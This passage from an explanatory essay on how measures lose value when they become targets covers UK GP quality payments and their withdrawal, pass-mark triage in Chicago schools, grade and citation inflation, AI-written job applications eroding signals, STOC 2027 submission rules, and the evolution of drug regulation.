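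Evidence on patients' health is also mixed. One study found that by the third year, hospital admissions that the rewarded care should prevent had fallen by about 8% relative to other admissions, although other policies may have contributed. Another found that deaths from the conditions the QOF covered did not fall faster than in comparable countries. Patients also reported being slightly less likely to see the same doctor over time.

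There were also signs of gaming. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower and closer to the target than readings taken at other times of the year.

The QOF therefore gives only limited support for diversification. Neglect of unrewarded care was modest, but every practice in the country had the same broad scheme, so nobody knows whether a scheme with ten indicators would have caused more neglect. Even with 146 indicators, the QOF covered only part of a doctor's work. Measuring so much also took time, which was one reason the scheme later shrank.

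### What happened when the payments stopped

Withdrawing a reward is another way to test whether it had an effect. In 2014 the QOF stopped rewarding many indicators. Minchin, Roland and colleagues followed 12 of these, and six that were still rewarded, at 2,819 English practices (*Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, 2018). Recorded care fell immediately on all 12 and changed little on the other six.

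The size of the fall depended on how the care was recorded. The share of patients with high blood pressure whose records showed lifestyle advice fell by 62 percentage points. Doctors had to enter this advice themselves, so many may have kept giving it without recording it, or may have recorded advice they barely gave when they were paid for it. The 12-point fall in thyroid tests, which laboratories report automatically, is better evidence that care itself changed.

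Scotland abolished its whole scheme of financial incentives for primary care in 2016 to reduce paperwork and give doctors more time for patients, while England kept it. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 indicators in the two countries. Three years after the change, ten were significantly lower in Scotland than the comparison with England predicted. Records of care plans for people with serious mental illness were 40 percentage points lower than predicted, and foot checks for people with diabetes were 23 points lower. There was no significant difference in flu vaccination or in drugs to prevent blood clots in patients with heart disease.

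Recorded blood pressure control also fell, by between 13 and 19 points depending on the condition. But the QOF counted a patient with no recent reading as a failure. Suppose 90 of a practice's 100 patients have their blood pressure under control. The practice scores 90% if it measures everyone, but only about 72% if it measures 80 patients chosen at random, even though nobody's blood pressure has changed. We therefore can't tell from the Scottish figures how much patients' health suffered.

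Where researchers could compare the same or similar indicators, the median gain three years after a reward began was 1.4 points, and the median loss three years after one ended was 3.9 points. Ho and colleagues suggest that the payments may have weakened doctors' internal motivation to maintain good care, which would fit the concern that rewards imply people would not otherwise do their jobs well. But the gains may look too small because care was already improving when payments began. Still, the reversal suggests that a regulator should not expect good habits to continue after it stops paying for them.

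Replacing a scheme may be less disruptive than ending it. In the London borough of Tower Hamlets, 29 of 36 practices chose to leave the QOF for a local payment scheme that encouraged more holistic care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, found a statistically significant but small reduction associated with the change. This result is less informative than Scotland's because the practices chose whether to switch and the study compared only two financial years.

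### Pupils near the pass mark

The QOF rewarded practices for each extra percentage point between two thresholds. Many school systems instead count how many pupils reach a pass mark. No Child Left Behind, a US law whose requirements took effect in Chicago's schools in 2002, judged schools largely by the share of their pupils who tested as proficient.

*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) studied the introduction of No Child Left Behind in Chicago, along with a similar local reform in 1996. After both reforms, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils whose previous achievement was in the middle of the range, but not among those whose achievement had been lowest. Slides for a talk by Neal and Schanzenbach quote a teacher from a press report: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The teacher said the school also told staff to cross off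 those who were sure to pass and to concentrate on the rest.

Suppose each hour of extra help raises a pupil's score by one point and the pass mark is 60. With 30 hours, a teacher can bring ten pupils from 57 to 60 or one pupil from 30 to 60. A school that wants more passes will help the ten. If the government rewarded the average score instead, an hour would raise it by the same amount whichever pupil received the help. The bonuses in Andhra Pradesh were closer to this, because they depended on the average improvement of a teacher's pupils.

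The system in Chicago could fail some pupils even if its tests remained useful. The pupils furthest behind gained least, although the law's stated aim was to leave no child behind. Those in the middle may have learned more, and a government that cared only about the number of proficient pupils could reasonably call this a success.

Pass marks can still be useful. In the simulation of research funding, a lottery open only to laboratories that met a standard of rigour worked well because each laboratory had to meet the standard itself. The Chicago rule instead counted passes across a whole school, so a school could make up for neglecting one pupil by getting another to pass. A rule that also gave credit for progress below the pass mark would reduce the incentive to neglect pupils.

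### Why Princeton could not stop alone

A regulator may know that its measure has become less informative and still be unable to fix it. When Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation, no similar university followed, and John and colleagues report that students began ranking Princeton lower. They call this a first-mover disadvantage, because whoever changes first suffers a harm that the others avoid.

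Suppose employers interview any graduate with an average of at least 3.6 out of 4. If a university lowers every grade by 0.2, its graduates still rank in the same order, but someone who would have had 3.7 now has 3.5 and gets no interview. Employers could correct for this by adding 0.2 to that university's grades, but they would have to know about the policy and bother to adjust, and applicants could not be sure that they would.

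If all universities lowered their grades together, employers would have to change their cut-off, and no university's graduates would be at a disadvantage. A single university could also print the average grade for each course beside the student's own so that employers could compare grades, but this would help only if employers used the averages. The obstacle in this case is coordination, which a better grading scheme would not remove.

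### When everyone gains from an inflated measure

In science, universities and funders often judge researchers by how many papers they publish, how often others cite them and which journals accept them. The organisations best placed to correct such a measure may benefit when it is inflated. Hanoi's officials, by contrast, lost money when people farmed rats, so they had a reason to stop it.

Watve, who also commented on John and colleagues' article, argues that the players in academia can push one another's proxies further from their goals. Suppose a journal has published 200 articles that have been cited 600 times, an average of three citations each. If it persuades researchers to add two unnecessary references to those articles in each of 100 new papers, the total rises to 800 and the average to four. The journal becomes more prestigious, everyone who publishes in it has a more impressive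 record, and their funders can report that the money went to leading researchers.

None of these parties has an immediate reason to object. The losers are readers who rely on citations to find good work, and researchers whose journals do not use the same tactics. They are scattered and may not know that anything has happened.

Bevan and Hood describe a similar problem in the Soviet Union, where the bodies that supervised factories were judged by the same figures as the factories, so they tended to overlook gaming or even encourage it. Bevan and Hood suggest that the British government may also have preferred not to look too closely at its hospital figures. Gujarat's pollution audits improved when auditors no longer depended on the plants for their income. Checks by people who gain nothing from high scores might also improve research metrics, but evaluators who know a field well and have no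 stake in its reputation may be hard to find.

Adding measures doesn't necessarily help if the same parties benefit from all of them. John and colleagues cite research on an academic version of the proxy treadmill. For example, counting mentions on social media gives researchers and journals a reason to promote papers there, whether or not the papers are good.

### When AI makes a signal easy to produce

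A measure can also lose its value because technology makes a good result easier to produce. Writing a cover letter for a particular job used to take effort, which employers could use as a sign of a candidate's ability and interest. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short projects. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers whose applications were closely tailored to the job before language models such as ChatGPT became available, but not afterwards.

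Galdin and Silbert also used a model of the market to estimate what would happen if written applications carried no information about ability. Employers would hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulation is of an extreme case, but it suggests that the old letters were useful, even though candidates had always written them to impress.

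As with peacocks' tails, a signal stops distinguishing strong candidates from weak ones if it becomes easier to produce only for the weak ones. Language models help poor writers most, because good writers could already write a convincing letter.

Academic conferences face a similar problem, including STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The organisers' statement, *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, the organisers limited each author to five submissions. Each submission is public, carries the authors' names and needs a video in which an author explains the work.

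The cap makes places scarce, so an author with eight papers has to choose the best five, however little effort the papers took to write. It doesn't constrain an author with only two. The video is meant to test understanding, which a polished paper no longer demonstrates. But an author could read out an AI-written explanation, and a good researcher might explain things badly on camera.

The effect of these rules is not yet known. To measure it, the organisers would need to find out whether the accepted papers were better, and whether their authors understood them better, than under the old rules. A count of submissions would not be enough, because nobody can observe how many papers authors would have submitted without the cap.

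### Revising the rules

Revising a measure can itself give people a reason to hold back. Bevan and Hood describe the ratchet effect, which arises when officials base next year's target on this year's results. Suppose a Soviet factory has a target of 100 units and can produce at most 125. If it produces 125, it earns a bonus once and then has to produce 125 every year, whereas producing 105 lets it go on earning bonuses for years. Researchers found clear ratchet effects in the cost targets of the English health service during the 1990s.

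Drug regulation is a more encouraging example of repeated revision. In the United States, a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people in 1937. The next year, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962 it also required companies to show that the drugs worked. Later rules required companies to register many clinical trials publicly, which made it harder to hide the ones that went badly.

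These revisions added evidence about things that the earlier rules had left out, rather than making the targets harder for companies that had done well. Much of that evidence came from randomised trials. A company can choose a favourable trial design, but it can't easily show that an ineffective drug saves lives.

Regulators still use proxies, and some have failed. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. In 1989 a large trial found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. The trial revealed the harm because it counted deaths as well as irregular heartbeats.

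More demanding trials also take longer and cost more, so patients may wait years for a drug that works, and companies may never develop some drugs. The harm from delay is harder to see than the harm from a dangerous drug, because nobody can identify the patients whom an earlier approval would have saved. A regulator that responds only to visible disasters may therefore keep adding requirements after they have begun to do more harm than good.
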